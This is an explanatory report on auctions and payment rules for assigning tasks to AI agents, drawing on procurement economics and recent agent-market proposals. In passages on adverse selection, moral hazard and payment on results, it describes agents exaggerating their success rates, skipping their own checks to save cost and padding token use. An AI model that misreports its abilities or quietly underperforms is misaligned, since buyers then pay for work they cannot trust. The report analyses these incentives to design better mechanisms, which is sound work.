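# AI agents bidding for tasks: how incentives go wrong when quality is hard to measure

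## How bidding assigns work to agents, and what a bid does not show

In a task auction, agents bid to do a piece of work, and a rule determines the winner and the payment. Economists also call this a reverse auction or a procurement auction, because the sellers compete and the price falls. Governments buy roads and school meals this way, and researchers and companies now propose to do the same for the work of AI agents. An AI agent here is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task for someone, such as fixing a bug, booking a trip, or writing up research on a question.

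The buyer, meaning whoever wants the task done and runs the auction, seldom knows what the work costs each agent or how well each will do it. Bidding is appealing because competing bids reveal costs without any investigation. They reveal much less about quality, because agents bid before doing the work, and a careless agent can bid low as easily as an efficient one.

### The Contract Net Protocol

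Computer programs bid for tasks decades before there were large language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how the computers in a network could share out work without a central controller. Any computer, or node, can be a manager, which has a task to hand out, or a contractor, which carries one out, and is often both at once for different tasks.

Smith's worked example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over an area. A manager with computing power but no sensors starts by broadcasting a task announcement, which later versions of the protocol term a "call for proposals". The announcement contains a brief description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (here, having a sensor and being in the right area), the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received, and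 when it becomes idle it bids on the best one, which for the sensors is the one from the nearest manager.

In its bid, a node gives its position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The manager ranks bids as they come in. It may award the contract as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, or wait until the deadline and choose the best one. The award message names the sensors that the contractor must use. The contractor sends interim reports if the manager asks for them, and a final report with the result. It can also divide its task into subtasks and announce those, which makes it a manager itself.

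Bids in Smith's protocol include no price. A bid describes what a node can do, and the manager picks the description that suits the task. Smith credits an earlier system with a cruder version, in which a bid measured how much spare memory a machine had. Smith had little need to worry about false bids, because the same user wrote the procedures by which every node ranked tasks, composed bids and judged them. A node also earned nothing by winning a contract, so it had no incentive to claim a sensor it lacked. Smith called the purpose "cooperative task execution", and *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) includes cooperation in its definition of the field. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can notice and announce the task again, but this does not protect against a contractor that overstates its abilities and hands in poor work on time.

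### Bids among strangers

FIPA, a standards body for software agents, adopted Smith's protocol, and *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for language-model agents to outsource subtasks to one another, still lists it among the basic ways to assign work. The paper also describes where the protocol fits such agents badly. A language model's skills are hard to describe in a standard form, and the model does not always succeed when it uses them, so a manager cannot rely on its bid as Smith's managers could rely on a list of sensors.

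Ownership makes a bigger difference. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, a scheme for routing requests among agents on an open network, note that early systems of cooperating language-model agents were centrally controlled and designed on the assumption that agents would cooperate. When independent companies host the agents and each company's costs are private, the companies may misreport what their agents can do or serve only the requests that suit them. Liu and colleagues set part of this problem aside by having a trusted intermediary compute each agent's cost from the number of tokens it processes (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill). They therefore treat the agents' costs as honest and study only how clients might lie.

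Common ownership does not guarantee honest bids either. If a company trains each of its agents on that agent's own earnings, they will bid for profit much as agents with different owners would. Eisenstein (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, experimented with a market in which self-interested agents solve multi-step tasks through a series of auctions. The agents learned to shade their bids, meaning they held them back from their true valuations to keep a margin. Some margin seems to be needed, because exact clones competed their profits down to zero, but a market with no competition broke down. Between those extremes, the agents stayed in business and still solved most of the tasks at low cost. A market can therefore work without truthful bids, but the buyer, unlike Smith's managers, cannot take those bids at face value.

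### Three agents and one task

The rest of this report uses an example in which three agents can attempt a task. The task is worth 100 to the buyer if an agent does it properly, and nothing otherwise.

| Agent | Cost of the attempt | Success rate | Expected value to the buyer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30% | 30 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 90% | 90 | 50 |

Surplus is the expected value of the finished work minus the agent's cost of doing it. The payment does not affect surplus, since it only moves money from the buyer to the agent. Hiring agent C gives the largest surplus by a wide margin.

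Suppose the buyer sees none of the success rates and gives the task to the lowest bidder. If the winner receives its own bid, each agent has a reason to bid above its cost. Agent A, whose cost is 20, bids 29 if it guesses that nobody else will go below 30. Under the second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so A gains nothing by bidding above its cost. If the lowest rival bid is 30, A wins with any bid under 30 and receives 30 regardless. If the lowest rival bid is 15, A can win only by bidding below 15, and it would then receive 15 for work that costs it 20. Bidding exactly 20 is never worse for A than any other bid, whatever its rivals do. Economists call a set of rules with this property a truthful mechanism.

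*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) uses this rule, citing William Vickrey's 1961 work, to design a market in which companies that run language models compete to answer a user's queries. In its example, one provider charges $0.06 a token and has a cost of $0.01, and another charges $0.07 and has a cost of $0.04. With fixed prices, the user pays $0.06. If the two had to compete, the first provider would lower its price to about $0.04, below which the second would lose money. The example assumes that both models give answers of similar quality.

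That condition fails in the three-agent example. All three agents bid their true costs, and A wins with a bid of 20 and is paid B's bid of 30. A's work is worth 30 to the buyer on average, so the buyer gains nothing on average and the whole surplus is A's profit of 10. Hiring C would have produced a surplus of 50, but A won because its cost was lowest.

A bigger budget does not improve the result, because A still wins and still receives 30. Adding bidders can make it worse. If an agent D joins that costs 10 and succeeds one time in ten, D wins and receives 20, and the buyer loses 10 on average. Removing bidders can help. Without A, B wins and receives 40 for work worth 60, so the buyer is 20 better off than when A was competing. Hiring the highest bidder would not solve the problem, even though the more expensive agents are better, because A would then bid high.

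This reasoning assumes that more capable agents cost more to run, which need not be true. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Exchange*, a proposal for an auction platform for agents, argue that specialised agents often outperform larger models in their own domains and cost less to run. Where that holds, the lowest bidder also does the best work, so a lowest-price auction works well. But the buyer doesn't know whether its task is one of these cases.

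### Hidden ability and hidden effort

Economists call it adverse selection when a buyer chooses worse agents because it cannot see their ability beforehand, and moral hazard when an agent saves effort that the buyer cannot observe. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) applies both to AI agents with a short model. An agent has a type θ, which is its ability, and chooses an action a, which is its effort. The job yields a partly random value Z(θ, a) and costs the agent c(θ, a). The buyer sees neither θ nor a, so the payment p can depend only on the resulting value, and the agent's payoff is p(Z(θ, a)) − c(θ, a).

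Now suppose the client cannot measure Z either, or not well enough to put it in a contract. Then p is a fixed fee. Effort raises the agent's costs but not its income, so the agent does best with the cheapest action that passes for doing the job.

The lowest-price auction above is a case of adverse selection. Moral hazard would remain even if the buyer had found C. Suppose C succeeds 90% of the time because it checks its own work at length. Without the checks, it would cost 20 and succeed 30% of the time, like A. On a fixed fee of 60, C earns 20 if it checks and 40 if it does not, so it has a financial incentive to skip the checks, even though they cost only 20 and add 60 to the value the buyer can expect.

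An AI agent's ability is most uncertain when the agent is new, and Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to performance on real work. On effort, they observe that an agent paid by the token gains from needlessly long answers, and that the client cannot see much of what an agent does, such as changing files in the background.

Agents could state their success rates in their bids. Yang and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which three bidders compete to arrange a business trip to Beijing, each quoting a price and a success rate (85%, 90% and 95%). If agents reported these rates honestly, the buyer could subtract each offer's price from its expected value. In the example of agents A, B and C, C would then come first with 50, ahead of B with 30 and A with 10. But if agents report their own rates and receive a flat fee whether or not the work succeeds,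 they lose nothing by claiming a higher rate and improve their chances of winning. All three would claim 100%, and A would win again with a score of 80, against 70 for B and 60 for C.

A second-price rule does not help with these claims either. It would let A charge the fee that brings its score down to the runner-up's 70, which is still 30. Had A claimed only 95%, the fee would have been 25, so exaggerating raises A's pay. If C alone were candid about its 90%, it would fall further behind. The case for paying on results starts from the need to penalize claims that turn out false.

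### When the buyer finds out

How much this harms a buyer depends on when, if ever, it learns how good the work was. Economists distinguish search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use, and credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even afterwards.

Very little of what agents sell is a search good, meaning one whose quality the buyer can check before buying, because the work does not exist when the agent bids. The buyer can look at samples of earlier work. The buyer can also have every agent do the whole task and choose among the results, but then someone has to pay for the rejected attempts.

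A script to convert a folder of files is an experience good because the buyer can judge it by running it, though a fault may surface months after the buyer has paid. A security review that reports no weaknesses is close to a pure credence good. A careful reviewer and an idle one can submit the same report, and the buyer hired a reviewer because it could not do the review itself. A summary of the research in an unfamiliar field is almost as hard to judge, though the buyer can at least look up a few of the references.

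An auction rule can use only part of what the buyer learns. Quality is verifiable if someone can establish it after delivery well enough to base payment on it. A buyer may be quite sure that a market report is superficial but be unable to prove it to the agent's owner or an arbitrator. The buyer can still use that knowledge to choose an agent next time, but not to change the payment for this report.

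The market that Rontogiannis and colleagues design is at the easy end of this range, but it still requires a platform that can grade each answer and queries that are numerous and alike. The user sets a minimum average quality. The platform scores every answer between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average for each provider. A provider stays in the competition as long as its average, plus an allowance that is larger when the platform has seen fewer of its answers, reaches the minimum. The lowest bid among the remaining providers wins, with some preference for providers that have had few queries. The test problems were mathematics and question answering from standard benchmarks.

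A minimum success rate keeps bad agents out but gives a better agent no credit for exceeding it. Suppose the three agents compete in that market for a task that recurs many times. With a minimum of 50%, A drops out once it has failed often enough. B then wins and receives 40. The buyer gains 20 per task, which is better than nothing, but the total surplus is 30, whereas C would have produced 50. With a minimum of 80%, only C remains, so no rival bid sets the price and the platform pays a maximum that it fixed in advance.

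### Where AI agents bid for work now

Most bidding among AI agents is still confined to research papers. Agents bid for steps of a job inside one system, for queries that users send to language models, or for tasks in open marketplaces.

Eisenstein's market and the scheme of Bhatt and colleagues both belong to the first setting. In the latter, an agent compares the cost of doing a subtask itself with the price another agent quotes, and also considers delay and risk. On 240 real tasks, the scheme cut costs by 20.3% when the agent occasionally chose at random, but by only 1.9% when it always followed its own estimates. This suggests that prices and skill descriptions alone were a weak basis for choosing a contractor.

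Query routing is closer to everyday commerce, since platforms that pass a user's query to one of many models already exist. Rontogiannis and colleagues report that providers on these platforms typically charge a fixed price per token, though some routers let providers compete on their rates. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes replacing the central router, which has to profile or train for every new model, with an auction. Each provider would estimate its own performance and cost and bid a single surplus score, and the buyer would keep only an evaluator that judges the answer afterwards. The buyer would then depend on that evaluator and on how well providers can predict their own success.

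Open marketplaces where agents bid for tasks exist, but they are new. NEAR AI (2026) announced one in which a user posts a task with a budget, agents submit a price and a timeline, and the user picks a bid. A third party holds the money in escrow until delivery. The agent hands in its work with a verification hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash can show that nobody has altered the file since, but not whether the work is good. If the parties disagree about quality, another AI agent rules on the dispute. The announcement gives no figures on use.

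The Russian recruitment site SuperJob runs a marketplace where developers post résumés for their agents. An agent reads a vacancy, assesses whether it is suited to the job and sends an offer with a price and a deadline, according to Kommersant's *ИИ выходит на рынок труда* ("AI enters the labour market"). When the article was published, the service was in test mode and the agent's creator still settled the details with the employer. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reported the launch of another marketplace in June, with automatic micropayments and lasting reputations for the agents.

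Researchers have also built an experimental marketplace, *Diagon* (2026), where agents browse contracts and submit sealed bids, each with a price and a free-text proposal. The agent who posts the task can cheat too, and one thing the experimenters record is how often it pays less than 95% of the winning bid.

Firmer numbers exist for payments than for auctions. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted transactions over x402, a protocol that lets programs pay one another in digital dollars for services such as access to a data source. Their data, collected on August 3, 2026, cover 30 days and include 11.64 million payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, worth $639,049. That comes to about five and a half cents per payment, and less than eight dollars a month for the average seller. Collecting bids would hardly be worthwhile for such small purchases.

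## The case for paying on results

One remedy for exaggerated bids is to base payment on whether the work succeeds, so that an agent that overstates its chances bears the cost. The buyer then only has to recognise success when the work arrives, without investigating the agents beforehand or watching them work.

### Bidding on price and quality together

The simplest way to apply this idea is to let agents promise a level of quality and hold the winner to its promise. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, modelled government purchases in which each firm bids both a price and a quality, and the buyer ranks the bids with a formula. Economists call this a scoring auction, and the score is usually the value of the promised quality minus the price. Under one of Che's payment rules, the second-score rule, the winner must deliver a combination of price and quality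 that matches the second-best score. It therefore keeps the margin by which it beat its closest rival, as in a second-price auction.

American highway agencies use such a formula, called "A+B bidding". *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that 38 states had adopted it by 2003 for large projects where time matters. The agency adds a charge to each contractor's price for every day of construction, to reflect the time drivers lose. If the charge is $20,000 a day, a bid of $5 million and 100 days totals $7 million and loses to a bid of $5.4 million and 60 days, which totals $6.6 million.

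Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer does better with a scoring auction than with a price-only auction that sets a minimum quality. Their proof allows for suppliers that differ in more than one way, so that one firm may be cheapest for the basic product and another for the improvements. They also discuss Che's finding that the buyer's best formula gives quality less weight than the buyer actually places on it, because a heavier weight would widen the most efficient firms' lead and let them keep more profit. Once the bids are in, the buyer will be tempted to abandon it, so the buyer must commit to the formula in advance.

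These results depend on quality that a contract can specify. Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024) state this condition in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* when they review the case for scoring auctions over price-only ones. A highway agency can count the days a project takes. A buyer of AI work can check an agent's response time or the format of a file, but it cannot check a success rate on a single job. If agent C promises 90% and fails, the buyer does not know whether this was the one failure in ten or whether C's real rate is 30%. A platform that grades thousands of similar answers can estimate the rate, as in the market that Rontogiannis and colleagues designed, but the buyer of one unusual job has only one result.

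### Payments that depend on one result

*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) shows how to pay when the buyer has only that one result. In the paper's model, each agent privately knows its cost c and its probability of success p. It reports both to the buyer, who values the finished task at V. The buyer hires the agent whose reports give the highest expected surplus, V × p − c.

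The buyer must still decide what to pay the winner. The general rule for truthful auctions, of which the second-price rule is a special case, pays a participant the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else. Here that is the value the winner is expected to bring the buyer, minus the runner-up's score, which is the surplus the buyer could have had without the winner. The rule fails if the buyer relies on the winner's own report of its success rate. Agent C would receive 90 − 30 = 60 for an honest report, but 70 if it claimed certainty. Agent A could claim 100%, beat C's score of 50, and collect 100 − 50 = 50 for an attempt that costs it 20 and usually fails.

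This payment rule works in an ordinary purchase because a bidder's private information concerns only its own costs, and its payment is not calculated from its own bid. Here the private information also determines what the buyer gets, so the payment depends on what the agent claims about itself. Porter and colleagues show that if every agent had zero costs, each would do best to claim a success rate of 100%, whatever its real ability.

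Paying a fixed sum on success and nothing on failure is an improvement, but it does not solve the problem either. Suppose the buyer offers 60 for success and picks the agent with the best report. A would stay away because it would lose 2 on average. B would expect to earn 6 and C 14, so both want the job, both claim certainty, and the buyer still cannot tell them apart.

Porter and colleagues change one term in the standard payment, replacing the winner's claimed probability with the actual result, which is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The winner receives V minus the runner-up score on success and owes the runner-up score on failure. Losing agents receive nothing. If no agent has a positive score, nobody gets the job.

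If agents A, B and C report honestly, their scores are 10, 30 and 50. C wins and the runner-up score is 30, so C receives 70 if it succeeds and owes 30 if it fails. C's average payment is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 30 = 60, which leaves an average profit of 20 after its cost of 40. The buyer gains 30 either way, because it pays 70 for work worth 100 if C succeeds, and gets no usable work but collects 30 if C fails. In effect, C buys the job for 30 and keeps whatever the work is worth.

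The winner may be neither the cheapest agent nor the most reliable one. In Porter and colleagues' example, the task is worth 210, and the agents have costs of 30, 100 and 60 and success rates of 50%, 100% and 90%. Their scores are 75, 110 and 129, so the third agent wins. It receives 100 on success and owes 110 on failure, for an average profit of 19.

### Why honesty pays

The proof starts with the best score among any one agent's rivals, called H. The agent cannot influence H, because H depends only on what the others report.

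If the agent loses, it earns nothing. If it wins, it pays its cost c, gives up H whether or not it receives V, and receives V with probability p. Its average profit from winning is V × p − c − H, which is its true score minus H. Neither of the numbers it reported appears in this expression, so its report can only affect whether it wins.

Winning is profitable when the agent's true score is above H and unprofitable when it is below, so an honest report wins exactly when winning is profitable. Misreporting changes the outcome only if H lies between the true score and the reported one. In that case, an agent that exaggerates wins a job on which it loses money, and an agent that understates misses a job on which it would have made money. This holds for every value of H, so the agent does not need to guess what its rivals will report or whether they are honest.

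The table shows what happens in the running example when agents lie and pay what they owe.

| Winner | True score | Runner-up score | Receives on success | Owes on failure | Winner's average profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, honest | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| A, claiming 100% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −40 | 50 |
| B, claiming 90% | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −20 | 50 |

The buyer gains when a weaker agent wins the job by lying, because that agent pays more than the full cost of the mistake. A is worse off, and the total surplus drops from 50 to 10.

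An agent's score can be accurate even if the success rate and cost it reports are not. As *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* points out, the result depends only on the score, so C could report certain success and a cost of 50 without changing the outcome. The buyer learns how much surplus each agent expects to produce, but it should not treat the reported success rates as forecasts.

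The same payments deal with hidden effort. Suppose again that C can skip its checks, which lowers its cost to 20 and its success rate to 30%. On a flat fee, C gained by skipping them. Now it would lose 20 (0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 − 20), whereas running the checks earns it a profit of 20. The checks raise the expected value of the work by 60 and C collects all of that increase, so it has the same reason to run them as the buyer would. Porter and colleagues built their model for agents that try and sometimes fail, but they argue that many of their results extend to agents that fail on purpose to save the cost.

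Paying on results offers more than most other proposals in this field. A single payment rule gets the job to the best agent, makes that agent work properly, and guarantees the buyer a gain, without the buyer having to judge any agent's ability. The difficulties are in the assumptions behind these results.

### What the buyer has to know

The buyer is a poor choice to decide whether the task succeeded, because it gains by lying. When C succeeds, an honest buyer ends up with 30. A buyer that keeps the work and reports a failure has something worth 100 and also collects 30 from C, for a total of 130, so lying gains it the full value of the task. The rule therefore works better when both sides accept a test in advance, such as a fixed set of checks that a program must pass, than when the buyer judges the work. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* adapts the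 rule to an evaluator that sometimes errs, provided the buyer commits to the evaluator before bidding starts.

The buyer must also know V and state it honestly. The proof shows that agents have no reason to lie, but it does not cover the buyer. Suppose the buyer announces that the task is worth 50 when it is really worth 100. The scores become −5 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. C still wins, but the runner-up score is now 0, so C receives 50 on success and owes nothing on failure. C's average profit falls from 20 to 5, and the buyer's average gain rises from 30 to 45. If the buyer announces 40, nobody takes the job. The temptation to understate V is the same one that leads Che's buyer to give quality too little weight. A buyer may also not know what a task is worth to it, and a literature review or a design sketch has no obvious V.

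The guarantee to the buyer can fail when a job has several parts, as many do. Porter and colleagues give an example with two tasks that are worth 3 together and nothing separately. One agent can do only the first task and another can do only the second, both without cost or risk of failure. If either agent were missing, the buyer would get nothing of value, so the rule credits each agent with the full 3, and the buyer pays 6 for something worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks are worth more together than apart, no payment rule can always make honesty the best policy, pick the best agents, and keep both the agents and the buyer from expecting a loss.

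If one task cannot start until another is finished, an agent can also lose money through no fault of its own. In an example about carrying an object along a route, the second carrier owes 2 when the first loses the object, even though the second never got to start. An AI agent that has agreed to test code would be in the same position if another agent never delivered the code. An agent's best report also depends on whether the other agent's report was true, so Porter and colleagues can show only that honesty is best as long as everyone else is honest.

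Finally, the agents have to be indifferent to risk. C makes 30 when it succeeds and loses 70 when it fails, so one failure cancels more than two successes. A company that runs C on a thousand such tasks can expect a profit of 20,000, give or take about 950, so it can ignore the risk on each one. A developer who offers a single agent on a marketplace may reasonably decline the same bet. An agent that is honestly mistaken about its abilities does no better than one that lies, since the payment depends on the result and not on what the agent believed.

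### Agents that cannot pay

The threat of owing 50 after a failure keeps A and B honest. Limited liability caps what an agent can be made to pay when it fails, which weakens or removes that threat. The cap may come from bankruptcy law, from an owner who has put no money into the business, or from the difficulty of finding the owner.

Suppose B claims a 90% success rate, beats C, and cannot pay its debts. It receives 50 in the 60% of cases where it succeeds and nothing otherwise, so it earns 30 on average, which exactly covers its cost. The lie would have cost B 20 if it could pay its debts, but here it costs nothing, and B would make a profit if its costs were slightly lower.

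A cheaper and worse agent does even better. Suppose agent E spends 4 on an attempt that succeeds one time in ten, which gives it a true score of 6. If it claims it is certain to succeed, it wins against C and receives 50 when it succeeds, or 5 on average, for a cost of 4. The buyer also gains 5 on average, compared with 30 in an honest auction. If E had to pay its debts, the same lie would lose it 44 on average.

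More generally, an agent that never pays for failure gains from winning as long as its reward for success, times its chance of success, exceeds its cost. If no agent could pay for failure, the auction would favour the agent with the lowest cost per success. That is E at 40, compared with about 44 for C, 50 for B and about 67 for A. Hiring E repeatedly is the cheapest way to get the task done if failed attempts do no harm and each new attempt has the same chance of success. But an agent that failed because the task was beyond it will probably fail again, and a failed attempt may do damage, for instance by corrupting the buyer's files. The agent should then owe the cost of the damage too, which makes the debt larger and harder to collect.

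In *Auctions and Contract Enforcement*, Spulber (1990) showed that if the penalty for default is low enough, bidders with different costs all make the same bid, so the auction no longer picks out the efficient ones.

*Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) explains why the bidder most likely to default tends to win. In its model, all firms face the same uncertain cost and differ only in their assets. Suppose a project will cost 80 or 120 with equal probability. A firm with plenty of assets bids 100, its expected cost. A firm with no assets bids 80, because it breaks even if the cost is 80 and goes bankrupt with nothing to lose if the cost is 120. A firm with assets of 5 bids 85. The firm with the fewest assets therefore bids lowest, and the auction gives the project to an insolvent firm whenever one takes part.

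More bidders make this worse. If one firm in ten is insolvent, 19% of auctions with two bidders will include at least one insolvent firm, compared with 65% of auctions with ten. Calveras and colleagues caution that their model leaves out the main benefit of competition, because all firms in it have the same costs and a new bidder can never be more efficient.

A situation like the one they model also arose outside construction. In 1996 the US government auctioned a block of radio frequencies, known as the C-block, for around $10 billion. It let the winners pay later on easy terms and did little to check their credit. Many overbid and then declared bankruptcy, and years later most of the defaulting firms' licences were still tied up in litigation.

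Roelofs (2025), in *Common Value Auctions with Default*, ran laboratory procurement auctions in which the job costs the same for every bidder but nobody knows the exact amount, and found that bidders bid more aggressively when they could default. In theory, the lower prices might sometimes leave the buyer better off. But in the experiments reported in a related dissertation, *Common value auctions with default*, the buyer was always better off when it did not allow default.

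These studies concern the risk that a job turns out to be expensive. *Pay for Performance in Procurement* (Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono, 2023) applies their reasoning to payment on results and presents the most serious objection to it. In its model, firms differ in both cost and assets, and the winner chooses how much effort to make and pays a penalty for poor performance if it can.

A small example shows their main result, that a stronger penalty can leave the buyer with a less efficient firm that makes less effort. A solvent firm can do a job for 100 and a firm without assets can do it for 105. Each has a 20% chance of performing badly. With a penalty of 10 for bad performance, the solvent firm adds the expected cost of 2 to its price, bids 102 and wins. With a penalty of 50, it has to add 10 and bids 110. The other firm still bids 105, because at that price it has no profit or assets to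 lose, and it now wins despite its higher costs. The most it can lose is its profit of 5, so it also has little reason to make an effort.

Replacing penalties with bonuses does not help, because Ganuza and colleagues find that only the size of the incentive affects who wins. They suggest this may be why real penalties are so weak. They cite an estimate that delays on California highway projects cost the public $1.75 million a day, while contractors paid a penalty of $40,000. Under the rule of Porter and colleagues, the payment for success exceeds the payment for failure by the full value of the task. This very strong incentive makes the rule especially vulnerable to bidders with nothing to lose.

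### Deposits and guarantees

The usual answer is to take a deposit from the winner before the work starts. The buyer, or preferably a third party, holds it and returns it if the agent succeeds. In the example of A, B and C, the honest winner C would deposit 30, the amount it owes if it fails. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* suggests that each provider keep a reserve on the platform to cover its failures. NEAR AI's marketplace instead holds the buyer's payment in escrow. This ensures that the buyer does not pay for missing work and that the agent gets paid for good work, but an agent that fails still loses only its costs.

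A deposit equal to the runner-up score covers the whole debt, so the original proof applies again. Much smaller deposits can also help, because weak agents expect to lose theirs often. Without a deposit, agent E would gain 1 on average by lying to beat C. With a deposit of 2, it would forfeit 1.8 on average and make a loss. B, which broke even without a deposit, would lose 4 with a deposit of 10.

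A deposit as large as an agent's true score is enough to keep that agent honest. B's true score is 30. If it puts down 30 and the runner-up score is also 30, B breaks even, and any higher runner-up score reduces what B receives for success. The worst agents therefore need the smallest deposits to deter them. But the buyer does not know the true scores, so the safe choice is still to ask for the full debt.

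Deposits exclude honest agents that can't afford them. If C cannot raise 30, B beats A by 30 to 10, the total surplus falls from 50 to 30, and the buyer's gain falls from 30 to 10. This hardly matters for small tasks done by large companies, but it may matter a good deal in a market meant to attract independent developers.

In construction, firms that cannot guarantee their own work buy a surety bond. A specialised company promises the buyer that the contractor will finish the job. If the contractor fails, the company either completes the work or pays compensation up to the amount of the bond, so it has a strong reason to examine the contractor's skills and finances first. Calveras and colleagues show that surety bonds reduce, and sometimes eliminate, the problem of insolvent low bidders. They also find that the American practice of requiring bonds for the full contract price can be excessive.

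A similar guarantor for AI agents would judge an agent's ability before it has done the work, which the buyer could not do. It would do this better than the buyer if it could test the agent on many tasks or see its record with many customers. The guarantor would still need the accurate estimate of each agent's chances of success that the auction was supposed to make unnecessary, but only one specialist would have to make it, and that specialist would have its own money at stake.

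The buyer can also reduce the amount at stake, as Porter and colleagues show, if it can verify the agent's costs afterwards. It then reimburses the actual cost and adds a small share of the surplus that the work actually produced. In one variant, the share applies to the difference between that surplus and the runner-up score. With a share of 10%, C would receive 43 on success and 33 on failure, for an average profit of 2. A would still lose 4 on average if it lied to get the job. Both would receive some money even after a failure. An agent with very low costs could still end up owing a small amount. For example, E would owe 1.4 if it lied to beat C and then failed. When the agents report honestly, the buyer keeps most of the surplus.

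Costs may be easier to verify for language-model agents than for builders. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an intermediary already calculates each agent's cost from the tokens it processes. But the amount billed for those tokens may differ from what they cost the provider. If the true cost is less than 90% of the bill, a provider with a 10% share earns money on every unnecessary token. Small stakes also do little to deter providers from doing the work badly for other gains, such as time saved by cutting corners in ways the bill does not show.

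Deposits, guarantees and reserves have to stay in place until the outcome is clear. That takes minutes for a script the buyer can run at once. If a fault may surface six months later, the agent's money has to stay locked up for six months, and an agent that takes a hundred such jobs a month needs deposits on six hundred jobs at a time. If a security review found no weaknesses, it may never be clear whether the reviewer should get its deposit back.

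## The case against awarding on price when quality cannot be put in the contract

When nobody can check the quality of the work, the buyer cannot pay for results or run a scoring auction. It has to fix the fee when it hires the agent, so it can decide only whom to hire and at what price. Some economists argue that such a buyer should give bids little or no weight in choosing an agent.

### When the cheapest agent is the worst

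Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, studied a buyer whose suppliers know the quality of what they offer when the buyer does not. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient in this setting. The buyer often does best by making each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn.

Awarding on price goes wrong when better suppliers cost more and their value to the buyer rises faster than their cost. Each step from agent A to B to C adds 10 to the cost and 30 to the expected value, so C offers the largest surplus, but the lowest-price auction hires A.

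If payment cannot depend on quality, no rule for awarding the job can give a high-cost agent a better chance of winning than a low-cost one, even if the buyer would like it to. Suppose that under some rule an agent with a cost of 20 wins with probability P₁ and receives T₁ on average, while an agent with a cost of 40 wins with probability P₂ and receives T₂. The low-cost agent can copy the high-cost one's bid, so its own bid must earn it at least as much: T₁ − 20P₁ ≥ T₂ − 20P₂. The high-cost agent can copy the low-cost one's bid too, so T₂ − 40P₂ ≥ T₁ − 40P₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves 20P₁ ≥ 20P₂, so P₁ ≥ P₂ whatever the buyer pays.

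The buyer can therefore at best give C the same chance of getting the task as A, by picking one of the three agents at random and offering it 40. All three would accept, since none has a cost above 40. The work is then worth 60 on average, so the buyer gains 20 on average, and the average surplus is 30. The table compares this with the auction and with lower offers, where the buyer moves on to another agent if the first one declines.

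| Rule | Who may get the job | Buyer's average gain | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | A | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed offer of 20 | A | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed offer of 30 | A or B | 15 | 20 |
| Fixed offer of 40 | A, B or C | 20 | 30 |

The buyer gains by paying more because the higher price brings C into the draw. A buyer that knows something about the agents need not draw at random. If it suspects C is the best, it can offer C the 40 first and gain 50.

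*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2026) restates the condition under which choosing an agent at random is best. Let v(q) be the value of the work done by an agent whose cost is q, so that hiring the agent produces a surplus of v(q) − q. If this surplus rises with q over the whole range of costs, a random choice maximizes expected surplus, and if it falls over the whole range, an ordinary auction does.

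The buyer's own gain depends on v(q) − q − F(q)/f(q), where F(q) is the share of agents with a cost of at most q and f(q) is the density of agents at that cost. The last term is there because a buyer who pays enough to attract agents with a cost of q also has to pay more to all the cheaper ones. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, this term equals q, so the buyer prefers a random choice only if the value rises more than twice as fast as the cost. For the total surplus, a random choice is better whenever the value rises faster than the cost. If it rises one and a half times as fast, a marketplace that wants the largest surplus should draw lots, but a buyer that wants to keep the savings should hold an auction.

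### Limits on what agents may bid

In many markets, quality improves quickly with cost over part of the range and slowly elsewhere. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, designed the lowball lottery auction for cases where the cheapest suppliers are the main worry. It is a second-price auction in which the buyer announces a floor as well as a maximum price. Suppliers with costs below the floor can take part but must bid the floor. If several do, the buyer draws one at random and pays it the floor price. A floor below every supplier's cost makes this an ordinary auction, and a floor at the highest cost makes it the fixed offer to a random supplier.

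In their example, two suppliers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a supplier with cost c does work worth 4c − 2c². Value therefore rises steeply with cost among the cheapest suppliers and hardly at all among the most expensive. The buyer gains 1/3 on average whether it runs an ordinary auction or picks a supplier at random and pays 1. With a price floor of p, the average gain is 1/3 + p³(1 − p)/3, which reaches its maximum of about 0.37 at p = 3/4.

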